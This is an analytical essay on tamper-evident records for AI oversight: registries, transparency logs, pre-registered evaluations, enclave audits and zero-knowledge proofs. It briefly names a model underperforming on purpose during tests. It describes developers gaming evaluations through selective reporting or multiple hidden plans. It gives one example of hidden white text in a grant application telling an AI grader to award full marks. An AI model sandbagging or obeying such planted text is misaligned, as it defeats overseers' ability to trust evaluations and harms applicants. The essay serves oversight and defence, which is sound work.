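The developer would also give its legal name and contacts, and state how much of the model is open to the public. The registry would impose no safety standard and require no particular test, because McKernon and colleagues judged the science of evaluation too immature. A developer that never checked whether its model helps with biological weapons could leave that part blank and still comply. This might give cautious company lawyers a reason to advise against testing.

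Even this modest scheme needs an office with the staff and expertise to run it. Cuéllar also questioned the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written with Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024). Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that a licensing system could take months or years to establish and could favour well-resourced companies, and that many of these concerns also apply to registration. McKernon and colleagues try to limit the burden by excluding licences and asking mostly for information that developers already have.

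### Checking whether a model is registered

Only approved officials could read the entries, but anyone could search a public portal to check whether a particular developer had registered a particular model. Businesses and individuals would need the portal because they would have to check that any qualifying model they use is registered, or face fines. For large organisations, these fines could reach a substantial percentage of annual turnover. Developers who failed to register would also face fines, but McKernon and colleagues expect the loss of customers to be the main incentive to comply.

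The portal resembles Chrome's check for a logged certificate but is much weaker. Chrome checks automatically on every connection, while a customer would have to remember to visit the portal and then trust its answer. Each receipt Chrome checks also belongs to one exact certificate, whereas the portal confirms only a name, so its answer stays the same if a developer replaces the model behind that name with a retrained one.

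A missing entry is also ambiguous. Chrome requires receipts for every publicly trusted certificate, so a missing receipt has a clear meaning. But a customer who can't find a model on the portal can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the thresholds, because the developer keeps the relevant figures secret. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt, which still leaves the customer relying on the developer's word.

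They also suggest that the office issue each developer a digital certificate of registration, with a logo, and they compare this to the certificates behind the padlock in a browser. Software could check such a certificate automatically, which would improve on the portal. But DigiNotar's false certificates were also correctly signed. If an intruder or a corrupt official used the office's key to sign a certificate for an unregistered model, customers' software would accept it. The office could guard against this by logging every certificate it issues in a public transparency log and telling customers to reject any that lack a receipt. This would reveal nothing confidential, because the names of registered models would already be public.

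McKernon and colleagues rely on companies that build AI into phones, search engines and other software to refuse unregistered models, and don't expect the government to prosecute ordinary users. These companies have more to lose by refusing a model than a browser does by refusing a certificate. A site owner whose certificate fails can get another one, but a leading AI model may have no equal substitute, so a company that wants one has little reason to check its registration carefully. The threat of a fine has to outweigh the company's interest in using the model. Officials would also be tempted not to de-register a model that hospitals and banks already depended on.

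Blycha and colleagues want to register AI agents (AI systems that act without a person approving each step) and tie each one to a legally responsible person. Their design evaluates an agent's legal authority while it runs, and they advise organisations to admit only registered agents. Refusing an agent when it tries to act would be closer to what Chrome does than having a purchasing department search a registry occasionally. But they list a formal specification, a threat model and practical tests among their open questions.

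### Reasons for confidentiality

Much of the information a registry would hold could do damage if it became public. McKernon and colleagues give several examples. A rival could use the details of a model's design and training to copy it. Criminals could learn from test results which dangerous tasks a model can help with and where its safeguards fail. Thieves or saboteurs could target computing centres or the people with access to a model. Publication could also speed up a race in which developers neglect safety to keep up with one another.

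Other registries restrict similar information. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes whether it has approved a drug but protects proprietary trial data. The International Atomic Energy Agency restricts most of its records on the quantities and locations of nuclear material to authorised staff and member states. Restricted government records can still be breached, as happened in 2015 at the US Office of Personnel Management, where a breach affected 22.1 million records. McKernon and colleagues cite that case as a reason for the registry not to collect detailed hardware information at all.

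*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, calls for much more public disclosure through registers of "AI cards", short standard summaries of how an AI system performed on set measures. Each country's regulator would decide which results to publish. In the paper's example, two products for screening job applicants appear side by side, and the measures suggest that one discriminates directly by race and the other does so through applicants' postcodes. Employers and applicants could use that comparison, and it would be of little help to an attacker. A regulator would, however, have good reason to withhold a score for how well a system can design pathogens.

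Some of McKernon and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. They note that a private registry would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies. That would make it easier to set up but wouldn't protect anyone from harm. They also acknowledge that much of the basic information about a company is already public. The date of registration and the degree of openness could probably be published on the portal without harm.

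### A revised entry in two kinds of database

Confidentiality has a drawback that McKernon and colleagues don't address. Their security advice is about keeping intruders away from the entries, and it gives outsiders no way to check whether the office, or a developer with permission to make updates, has changed old entries.

Suppose a developer registers a model on 3 March, reports that it solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks, and releases it a week later. On 18 June criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network, and on 20 June the developer changes the figure to 26 of 40. In September the hospital sues, and its lawyers want to know what the developer told the government before release.

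In an ordinary database that holds only current values, the new figure has replaced the old one. The entry is dated 3 March and reads "26 of 40", so the developer appears to have disclosed the danger in full. If the office also keeps a history of changes, officials can see the revision, but the hospital has to trust that nobody edited the history.

Officials may also have reasons to edit the record. Suppose instead that the developer honestly reported 26 of 40 in March and the office did nothing. After the attack, an official changes the figure to 4 to hide the office's failure to act. The developer can produce its copy of the form but can't prove that it sent that version.

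Now suppose the office never overwrites anything. It adds every submission to a Merkle tree as a new entry, and each evening it publishes the tree's top hash and entry count in the official gazette, where libraries, newspapers and developers can save them.

| Date | Ordinary database | Database with a published daily hash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The entry reads "4 of 40" | Entry 1,151 reads "4 of 40"; the office publishes that evening's hash |
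| 19 June | No change | The office publishes a hash for 1,190 entries |
| 20 June | The entry reads "26 of 40" | Entry 1,192 reads "26 of 40, replacing entry 1,151"; the office publishes a hash for 1,195 entries |
| September | One figure, with no proof of its date | Both figures, each with a provable date |

When a court orders the office to disclose both entries, the office can attach three proofs. An inclusion proof ties entry 1,151 to the hash published on 3 March, so "4 of 40" was on record that evening. A second ties entry 1,192 to the hash published on 20 June. A consistency proof between the hashes of 19 and 20 June shows that the first 1,190 entries stayed the same. Entry 1,192 comes after them, so the office must have added it on 20 June. Each proof contains at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, and the hospital's expert can check all three against an old copy of the gazette.

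The hospital still doesn't know whether the model really solved only 4 tasks in March. The developer may have found a better way to test the model, or it may have lied. But the developer can no longer claim that it reported 26 before release. An official who secretly edited entry 1,151 would also be caught, because the altered entry would no longer match the hash published in March.

The office would also have to sign a receipt for each submission, so that it couldn't discard an inconvenient one and deny having received it. It should add a salt to each entry before hashing, because an inclusion proof usually reveals a neighbouring entry's hash, and someone might guess a short entry from that. Committing to each field separately would also let the office disclose one answer without the rest. The daily count of entries would reveal when somebody had registered something, which could alert competitors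 to a coming release. The office could hide this by adding blank entries every day.

### Signed build records

The published hash makes later changes to the developer's claim detectable, but it doesn't show that what the developer wrote is true. For some fields, a record made by someone else during training would be better evidence.

Software companies use a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets, base model and training set-up, and two established formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for these. A developer can still enter incorrect or made-up information.

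Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform, described in *AIBoMGen*, that writes each model's bill of materials itself. A user uploads a dataset, a base model and settings such as the number of passes through the data, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment. It records the settings, software environment and computing resources used, and hashes the input files, the finished model and the results. It then signs the bill of materials and a separate record of the training step. Anyone who has the model file and the signed records can use the platform's public key to check whether they match.

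In the tests, producing the records took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, which was about 3 per cent of the total time for the shortest run and under 0.2 per cent for the longest. The records were also small compared with the models and datasets. But Vandendriessche and colleagues ran these tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Their timing test varied the length of training but not the amount of data, and a larger dataset takes longer to hash. They report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to files, but in their security section they reason through types of attack and give no detection rates.

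That analysis also describes how an attacker might defeat the platform by breaking out of the isolated environment, stealing the signing key, or training on data that is valid in form but deliberately poisoned. Since one platform key signs everything, users must also trust the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, which would suit a registry well. They also suggest that organisations might later sign with their own keys. That would weaken a registry, because a developer's signature shows only that the developer stands by its own statement. They plan to publish the records in a transparency log in future work. Until then, the operator could sign two conflicting records of the same training run and show them to different people.

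In the hospital's case, a build record from before release would help explain the change from 4 to 26. If the March and June entries had the same model hash, the developer had retested the same model and got a different result; if the hashes differed, the developer had replaced the model. A build record could also support the registry's fields on training data and computing power, but it would not cover security measures, monitoring, or dangerous-capability tests that the developer runs later.

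Developers of the largest models could not use AIBoMGen as it stands. It handles only classification (sorting examples into categories) and regression (predicting numbers) on images and tables, and it does not support custom training code. Vandendriessche and colleagues offer it as a reference design, not a production service.

### Scores and status

| Feature | Registry as proposed in 2024 | With a published daily hash and signed receipts |
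|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | No | Yes, for anyone who saved an earlier hash |
| Public reading | No, only whether a model is registered | No change |
| Operators independent of the party being recorded | Yes, a government office | No change |
| A receipt on submission | Partly: a certificate shows registration but not what the developer entered | Yes |
| Someone who refuses what is not logged | Yes, if the government enforces it: business customers | No change |
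| Monitors with a reason to look | Partly: officials, but not the people a wrong entry could harm | No change |
| A narrow standard record | Partly: numbers and fixed categories, mixed with descriptions | No change |

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 registry proposal has been enacted, although the EU, China and some US states have enacted their own registration or reporting duties. AIBoMGen is a prototype.

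The weakness in monitoring is hard to fix while entries stay secret. A site owner can look for her own domain name in a certificate log, but an official who reads a test result of "4 of 40" cannot check it unless the office can run the test itself or commission someone who can. Computing power is easier to check, since an independent expert can estimate it from the hardware and the length of training. McKernon and colleagues set a 10 per cent tolerance for that figure, which presupposes an independent assessment, but they do not say who would carry it out.

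## Registering evaluations so that results can be checked

A registry entry such as "4 of 40 hacking tasks" can mislead even if nobody has altered it. The developer may have picked the test after seeing which ones its model did well on. It may have tested an early version and released a later one. Or it may have run other tests and left them out. A mechanism that solves one of these problems usually does little for the others.

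| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer planned the evaluation in advance | A commitment to the plan, dated by somebody else | The developer may have tried the tests before it committed |
| It tested the model it released | Attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof (which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs) | The test may be a poor one, or the model may have underperformed on purpose |
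| It reported every result | A numbered public log of plans and runs, with a duty to open every entry | The developer may have run tests outside the log |

### Twelve planned tests, nine results

Researchers in medicine and psychology often pre-register a study by filing the plan with a public registry before they collect data, so they can't later pretend that a lucky finding was the one they were looking for. AI developers could do the same, but they often have good reasons not to publish the plan. Published test questions tend to end up in some model's training data, and a plan for testing knowledge of pathogens might itself be dangerous. Developers can instead publish a salted commitment, which fixes the plan without revealing it.

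Suppose a developer plans 12 tests of a new model. On 2 March it writes a file listing the tests, the number of attempts the model gets at each, and the score that would count as dangerous. It adds a salt, hashes the result, and publishes the hash on a site it doesn't control. On 20 April it releases the model with a safety report that gives nine reassuring results. In May it publishes the file and the salt. Anyone can now hash them, check that the result matches the hash published on 2 March, and see that tests 4, 7 and 11 are in the plan but not in the report.

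The gap doesn't prove that the developer hid bad news. Test 7 may have had wrong answers in its key, and the developer may have run out of time for test 11. But the developer now has to explain the gap, which nobody would have known about without the commitment. A careful developer would also commit to each change of plan, with the reason, on the day of the change.

If test 11 is too dangerous to describe even in May, the developer can put the 12 tests into a small Merkle tree, each with its own salt, and publish the root and the number 12 in March. It can then open nine tests, each with an inclusion proof of at most four hashes. Readers learn nothing about the other three except that they exist. The developer could also use this method to hide a test that is merely embarrassing, so an auditor or regulator should have the right to see the unopened tests.

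### Committing to several plans

The developer can easily cheat by registering many plans and revealing only the one that suits the results. Suppose it expects at most three of the 12 tests to go badly. There are 299 ways to drop up to three tests from 12: one plan with all 12 tests, 12 plans with 11, 66 with ten and 220 with nine. A short script can write and hash all 299 in under a second. The developer gets every hash dated and waits for the results. If tests 4, 7 and 11 go badly, it reveals the plan that omits those three, and the report matches a plan with a genuine date.

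An ordinary timestamping service doesn't prevent this. It can confirm that a hash existed on 2 March but gives readers no way to find the 298 others. A numbered public log does, because every commitment takes the next number and appears under the developer's name:

| Entry | Date | Filed by | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 | 2 March | Developer A | No |
| 812 | 2 March | Developer A | Yes, nine tests |
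| 813 | 2 March | Developer B | Yes, 20 tests |
| 814 | 2 March | Developer A | No |

A reader who checks Developer A's report against entry 812 can also see that entries 811 and 814 are still closed. If the log is a Merkle tree with published roots, its operator can't remove those entries without detection.

For the log to work, a report should count as pre-registered only if it relies on a commitment under the developer's own name. Otherwise the developer could file alternative plans through other companies and adopt whichever suited it. Every entry should also carry a date by which the developer must open it or explain to an auditor why it won't, since some plans will stay closed for honest reasons, such as the company abandoning the model.

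Even with these rules, the commitment shows only that the plan existed by 2 March. The developer may have run all 12 tests in February, dropped the three that went badly and committed to the rest. A signed build record like those AIBoMGen produces would help if it showed that training ended after 2 March, because the developer could not have tested the finished model before then. But the developer could have tested a nearly finished version and learned much the same thing.

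### Who registers evaluations now

Some AI researchers already register hashes of their plans on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a general registry for studies in any field. The four registrations behind *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a paper on flaws in the testing of anomaly detectors, contain hashes of the study files at four milestones, spread over about 55 hours in October 2026. The first fixed the plan before the authors had looked at the combined results for the detectors they added. They kept the registrations private until the paper appeared, and readers can now check the released plan against the original hash. The evidence is weaker for the time between milestones and for the later follow-up work, because those dates come from the authors' private records.

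*Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a paper on models that predict the effects of actions, goes further in one respect, logging every access to the real outcome data as well as registering its plans. However, it prints some of its hashes shortened to 12 characters, which is enough for a label but too short for a commitment. An author could expect to find two different plans with the same 12 characters after roughly 20 million tries, which takes a laptop seconds.

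OSF also labels registrations with codes such as "zxar3" instead of consecutive numbers, so readers can't look for gaps in a sequence. An author who had filed ten plans and cited one would be hard to catch while the other nine were private.

No working registry dedicated to AI safety evaluations appears to exist, and what does exist is mostly advice. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for planning and reporting evaluations. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes it as a checklist for organisations that don't know how to start. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a project description on the funding site Manifund, presents a file format for committing to evaluation claims in advance. According to the description, a draft from the US standards institute NIST and a 48-author paper on auditing AI developers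 also favour fixing evaluation criteria in advance, but adoption of any checkable layer is close to zero.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed set of questions, in a reporting checklist based on recommendations from 52 papers on how to evaluate AI. One question is "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" Others concern whether the released model differs from the tested one, and the risk that unfavourable evaluations went unreported. The checklist also suggests using hashes of a pre-registration to support transparency when the full plan has to stay secret. It doesn't cover where to publish the hashes or how to stop someone from publishing several.

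Reuel and colleagues also built a website that gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and shows which details are missing. The field for a pre-registration link is filled in for 0.0 per cent of the 635 benchmarks. This figure does not measure how often developers pre-register, because the field belongs to the benchmark, not to each company's run of it, and the site gathers its data mostly from sources that may never have had a place for such a link. A more worrying finding is that for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so nearly all published results have no second measurement that might reveal selective reporting.

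*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a public database of research plans, linked to a journal that would publish negative results, and decides against it because private work would be missing, the field would have to cooperate, and conspicuous gaps might point novices towards dangerous research. Salted commitments partly address these problems, since nobody can read a plan that stays closed. But the paper also raises the concern that failing to publish after registering reveals too much, and a log that exposes unopened entries makes that worse. If a developer leaves a biology test out of an otherwise open plan, the omission itself reveals information. That seems acceptable for tests that decide whether a company may release a model, but harder to justify for ordinary research.

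### Running the test inside secure hardware

A plan and a log do not show which model took the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tackle this in the setting where it is hardest: the developer won't hand over its model, the auditor won't hand over its questions, and both must use a cloud provider that neither trusts. They use an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The protocol works as follows:

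1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a hash of the image together with the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check that signature and confirm that the image is the one they expect. The developer then sends the model, and the auditor the test code and questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
3. The enclave hashes everything it has received, runs the test, and puts out a single overall result.
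4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions. The statement goes into a transparency log.
5. When a customer wants to use the model, a second enclave fetches the statement from the log and hashes the model the developer has loaded. If the hashes differ, it stops. Otherwise, each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

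The last step links the test to the released model. If the audit stopped after step 4, the developer could sell a model other than the one tested. The last step works only if customers use the model through an enclave and check the statements.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to four bits per parameter to fit in memory. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

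| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip. But by their own figures, an ordinary processor outside the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the chip, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a graphics chip. The researchers expect that a graphics chip with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they left this for future work, and such chips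 couldn't yet be combined to hold larger models.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs language models inside protected virtual machines as a sign that the approach is becoming practical. A few companies also now offer attestation in consumer AI services. In this protocol, serving the model to customers costs more than testing it, because a test might use a few million tokens and customers use vastly more.

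Compression weakens the guarantee. The protocol lets a developer compress its model inside an enclave, audit the compressed version and deploy the original, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from the original. The statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the 16-bit one on general knowledge, though differences in context size account for some of the gap. If the compressed model also scored lower on a test of hacking skill, the audit would make the released model look safer than it is.

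Attestation also does not ensure that every result is reported. An enclave depends on the surrounding machine to pass on its messages, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication. Whoever runs the machine could therefore run the audit, see a bad result, drop the statement before it reached the log, adjust the model and try again. The log would then contain one genuine statement and no trace of the first run. To catch this, each run would need a numbered log entry before it starts, so that a missing result would leave a visible gap.

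### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

Attestation requires trust in the company that made the secure hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs can remove that requirement. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can prove that a model with secret weights (its parameters) produced the claimed answers. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

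The software translates the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints, and generates a large key for making proofs and a tiny one for checking them. For every test question, the developer runs the model and computes a proof that the weights turn this question into this answer. Each proof includes a hash of the weights. A reader checks the proofs, confirms that they all contain the same hash, and adds up the score. A customer who suspects that the developer has switched models can challenge a particular answer, and the developer must then produce a proof with the same hash. Each challenge checks only one answer, but random challenges would make regular substitution risky.

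The obstacle is the computation needed to make the proofs. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested, a version of nanoGPT, had 250,000 parameters. One proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, although anyone could check the result in under three seconds. Each token a language model produces needs its own proof, so a test with 500 one-token answers would take 16 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. Llama-3.1-8B is about 32,000 times larger. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a single token would take nearly three years, but this is a crude estimate because the time depends on the number of operations.

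South and colleagues conceded that their system was too slow for frontier models. Other groups have since worked on faster proofs, but Bicakci judged in April 2026 that the method still required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. For now it suits owners of small models, such as one that screens loan applications, who want to prove a fairness score without disclosing the model.

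### Tang's proposal for released models

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed a scheme for the models that the public uses. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on its safety tests. Tang points out that outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one on sale or that the test transcripts are complete. The "Model 4.5" that people use today may differ from the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow. Tang thinks operating system makers do better because their products come with a software bill of materials that gives a hash for each component.

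Tang suggests three steps. Every released version would include a hash in its name and would always give the same output for the same input. The company would run the system-card tests inside secure hardware, which would record complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. The company would also place an exact copy of the system in escrow and commit in advance to a condition for making it public, such as public models having overtaken it on every risk the company tracks. Once the copy was public, anyone could hash it, rerun the tests and compare the transcripts. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that particular outputs came from the committed model, though at present this works only for small models.

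The escrow is the most original part, because it would eventually let everybody check a hash that nobody can check at first. A company that had tested one model and sold another would face exposure years later. That may deter a firm that expects to be around, but it can't undo harm in the meantime. The company would also decide when its own condition had been met unless somebody else held the copy, and Tang doesn't specify who would. The hash must also cover more than the weights, because a company can change a model's behaviour a great deal by editing only its standing instructions or safety filters.

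Tang's plan for complete transcripts would expose a company that reported 4 solved tasks when the true number was 26. It wouldn't expose a second session that the company never mentioned, for the same reason that Schnabl and colleagues' protocol doesn't.

### The grant-evaluation design

The design closest to CT concerns a different kind of evaluation, in which an AI model is the examiner. Bicakci imagines a public agency that uses a language model to help score applications for research grants, with a human panel making the final decision. The agency can't publish the model and scoring rules, because applicants would tailor their applications to them. Rejected applicants still want to know that the agency used the approved model and rules on the text they submitted.

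When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software, and stores the list in a transparency log so that it can't change the definition of "approved" later. When an application arrives, the agency hashes the original file, strips out anything invisible, such as white text with instructions to award full marks, and hashes the cleaned version. It also records anything suspicious. Secure hardware then runs the model on the cleaned text and signs a bundle containing the hashes, the scores, the model's reasons and a timestamp from a trusted outside service.

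The bundle goes into an append-only log. Bicakci recommends a log in the style of Certificate Transparency, with a Merkle tree and consistency proofs. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the software matched the approved list, that the file was the one the applicant submitted, and that nobody has altered the scores since.

The applicant is in nearly the same position as a site owner in CT. She knows exactly what she sent, she loses money if the agency processed something else, and she could detect this by checking a single hash. But the bundles are confidential, so she has to rely on the auditor to check. The cleaning also takes place outside the secure hardware, so an agency could cut a paragraph from her proposal at that stage, and the auditor would notice only by repeating the cleaning on the original file and comparing hashes.

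Bicakci says that none of this shows that a score was fair, because a badly designed scoring rule passes every check if it is applied consistently. The design also leaves the agency in charge of its own list of approved software. Bicakci recognises this as a conflict of interest and would prefer an independent body to hold the list.

Almost the same structure could work for a safety test. The approved list would name the test and the conditions for running it, and the bundle would name the model. But, as with a government registry, there would be no equivalent of the disappointed applicant who could recognise a wrong entry.

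### Scores and status

| Feature | Reuel and colleagues | Numbered log of commitments | Schnabl and colleagues | South and colleagues | Tang | Bicakci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | No | Yes | Planned | No | Unclear: "immutable" record, method not given | Planned |
| Public reading | Yes | Yes, though plans stay closed at first | Yes, for results | Partly: whatever the developer publishes | Partly: hashes now, the rest later | Partly: the approved list only |
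| Operators independent of the party being recorded | Yes | Yes, if an outsider runs it | Not specified | No log | Not specified | Preferred for the approved list |
| A receipt on submission | No | Yes | Not described | No | Not described | Partly: an outside timestamp |
| Someone who refuses what is not logged | No | No | Partly: the enclave stops if the model doesn't match | No, but customers can challenge | No | No |
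| Monitors with a reason to look | Partly: researchers and rivals | Partly: rivals and journalists can count closed plans | Partly: customers and regulators | Partly: customers | Partly: anyone, after the reveal | Partly: applicants, through an auditor |
| A narrow standard record | Partly: common fields, mostly empty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: hashes and long transcripts | Partly: hashes and free text |
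| Status | Prototype | Idea | Prototype | Prototype | Idea | Idea |

PREP-Eval and the PRML format are individual drafts. Researchers already use the OSF registry, but having developers register safety evaluations there is still an idea.

Refusal of anything unlogged is the hardest feature to supply, and the owner of a test may be better placed to supply it than a customer or a regulator. A government institute could encrypt its secret hacking questions and release the key only to an enclave that presents a receipt from a public log, showing that run 7 of this test on the model with this hash is about to begin. A developer could then not run the test without logging it, because it would never see the questions. If it suppressed a bad result, the log would still list run 7 without a result. All the parts already exist except enclaves large enough for the biggest models. A developer could still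 write a similar test and practise on that, and the institute would have to guard its questions as carefully as a CA guards its keys.

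## Recording a developer's safety decisions

If a log shows that a model solved 17 of 40 hacking tasks, somebody at the company still has to judge whether that makes it dangerous, and whether to train it further, release it or hold it back. A safety decision record covers whether the company judged that the model had reached a risk threshold, what the company then allowed, who decided, when, and on what evidence. It also has to identify the exact model and the version of the company's rules that applied, because both change often.

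After an accident, people want to know whether whoever approved the release knew about the bad result, and whether the company raised its threshold after the score came in. Test logs can't show either. Ojewale and colleagues include approvals and waivers in their audit trail, which is for companies that build products on language models. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has to make decisions about training as well as release.

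### What developers publish and what they keep

Frontier developers usually publish a safety policy, which describes the risks they watch for, and a system card for each major release. These documents give the company's conclusion and the evidence it chose to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. The paper compared published policies with four categories of risk and found that the policies fully covered only information security. They partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as addiction. If a company has set no threshold for a risk, a record of its decision cannot show whether the model met one.

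Developers mostly keep the documents that explain their safety decisions inside the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see release checklists, logs of concerns that staff escalated to managers, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and incident reports. When developers let outside assessors see such material, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time. The public rarely learns the terms, and the developer can influence what the assessors examine and publish.

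*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases, which are assurance cases arguing that a system is safe. A risk report would collect the evidence on both sides, along with incidents, staff views, broken commitments, and the questions that nobody has enough evidence to answer. Redwood's reason is that researchers told to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons that it is, especially if they expect the company to go ahead anyway.

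The main objection to requiring companies only to report evidence is that developers should carry the burden of proof. Under such a requirement, "we found no compelling signs of danger" can sound like permission to proceed. Redwood agrees that developers should carry the burden but expects that requiring safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. A decision record can accommodate both views if the company must state its conclusion and, in a separate field, the strongest evidence against it.

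Redwood also proposes a way to handle secrets. The company would publish its redaction rules, and outside reviewers with no financial ties to it would say publicly whether it had followed them and whether the redacted passages mattered. Redwood suggests that companies start with pilots in which they control what the reviewers release.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who reads a company's decision records has to decide how much else to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

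| Level | Length | Records and access | What the audit can still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, written statements by the company, a little internal information about related decisions | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, decision records, release checklists, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
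| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, safety-related internal messages, major decisions as the company makes them | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, model weights, training data, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

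Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

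Tamper-evident logging across infrastructure appears only at AAL-4 because auditors at the lower levels take more on trust. At AAL-1 they take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 they check samples themselves, but assume that the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they assume that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. An AAL-4 auditor has to reach a sound conclusion even if a rich and determined company is trying to cheat, so a log that reveals tampering by its own keeper is most valuable at this level. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control and have in mind uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

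AAL-4 also requires far more than a hash chain, and nobody could currently carry out such an audit for a frontier developer. The logging would have to cover the whole infrastructure, using open-source tools that have been mathematically proven correct. Auditors would use hardware attestation and take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

A log of decisions is tiny by comparison and doesn't need to wait for any of it. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-2 finding in which the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". To confirm that, an auditor reads a checklist that staff say they completed months earlier. If an outsider held daily hashes of the decision log, the auditor could verify that the checklist existed before the launch.

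The decision record must cover the model's weights, instructions and filters, as the hashes in Tang's scheme do, and also the tools the model can use. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to these can make an audit misleading within days. An approval that names only the model will seem to cover configurations that nobody tested. Auditors can also miss risks by examining a well-controlled public product while the company runs a riskier model internally, so the log needs entries for internal use too.

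### An Internet-Draft for governance records

The most detailed format for such a log is in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), which specifies records that a company could keep about its AI systems. Lawrence Reilly, a consultant and the draft's sole author, submitted it to the IETF on 16 August 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit. The IETF has not endorsed it, and the "Standards Track" label on its first page indicates what Reilly intends. The draft expires on 17 February 2027 unless he renews or replaces it. It depends on several of his other drafts, including one that defines how to timestamp its records.

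Reilly observes that companies now answer questions about their AI with spreadsheets, questionnaires and signed policies. Nothing ties these answers to a date, and the company can rewrite them after an incident to describe a better system than the one it ran.

His basic unit is the system record, which describes one AI system in service. Some fields are public by default, including the system's name, purpose, model, status and level of human oversight. Commitments hide other fields, including the evaluations performed, the limits on what the system may do alone, and the role accountable for the system. The accountability field must name a role, never a person.

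Event records then track what happens to the system. The draft lists ten types, including registration, revision, evaluation, incident, suspension and withdrawal from service. It has no type for a decision that a model has reached a risk threshold or that the company may release it. Reilly wrote mainly for organisations that use AI systems, and his format is an awkward fit for model development.

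For each field, the company computes a separate salted commitment:

```
commitment = SHA-256(field name + zero byte + salt + zero byte + value)
```

The salt is a fresh random number of at least 128 bits. The hash includes the field's name so that nobody can present one field's value as another's. The commitments become the leaves of a small Merkle tree, and the record contains the commitments, the field names and the tree's root. To show a regulator one field out of eight, the company sends the value, its salt and three hashes. The regulator learns nothing about the other seven fields except their names.

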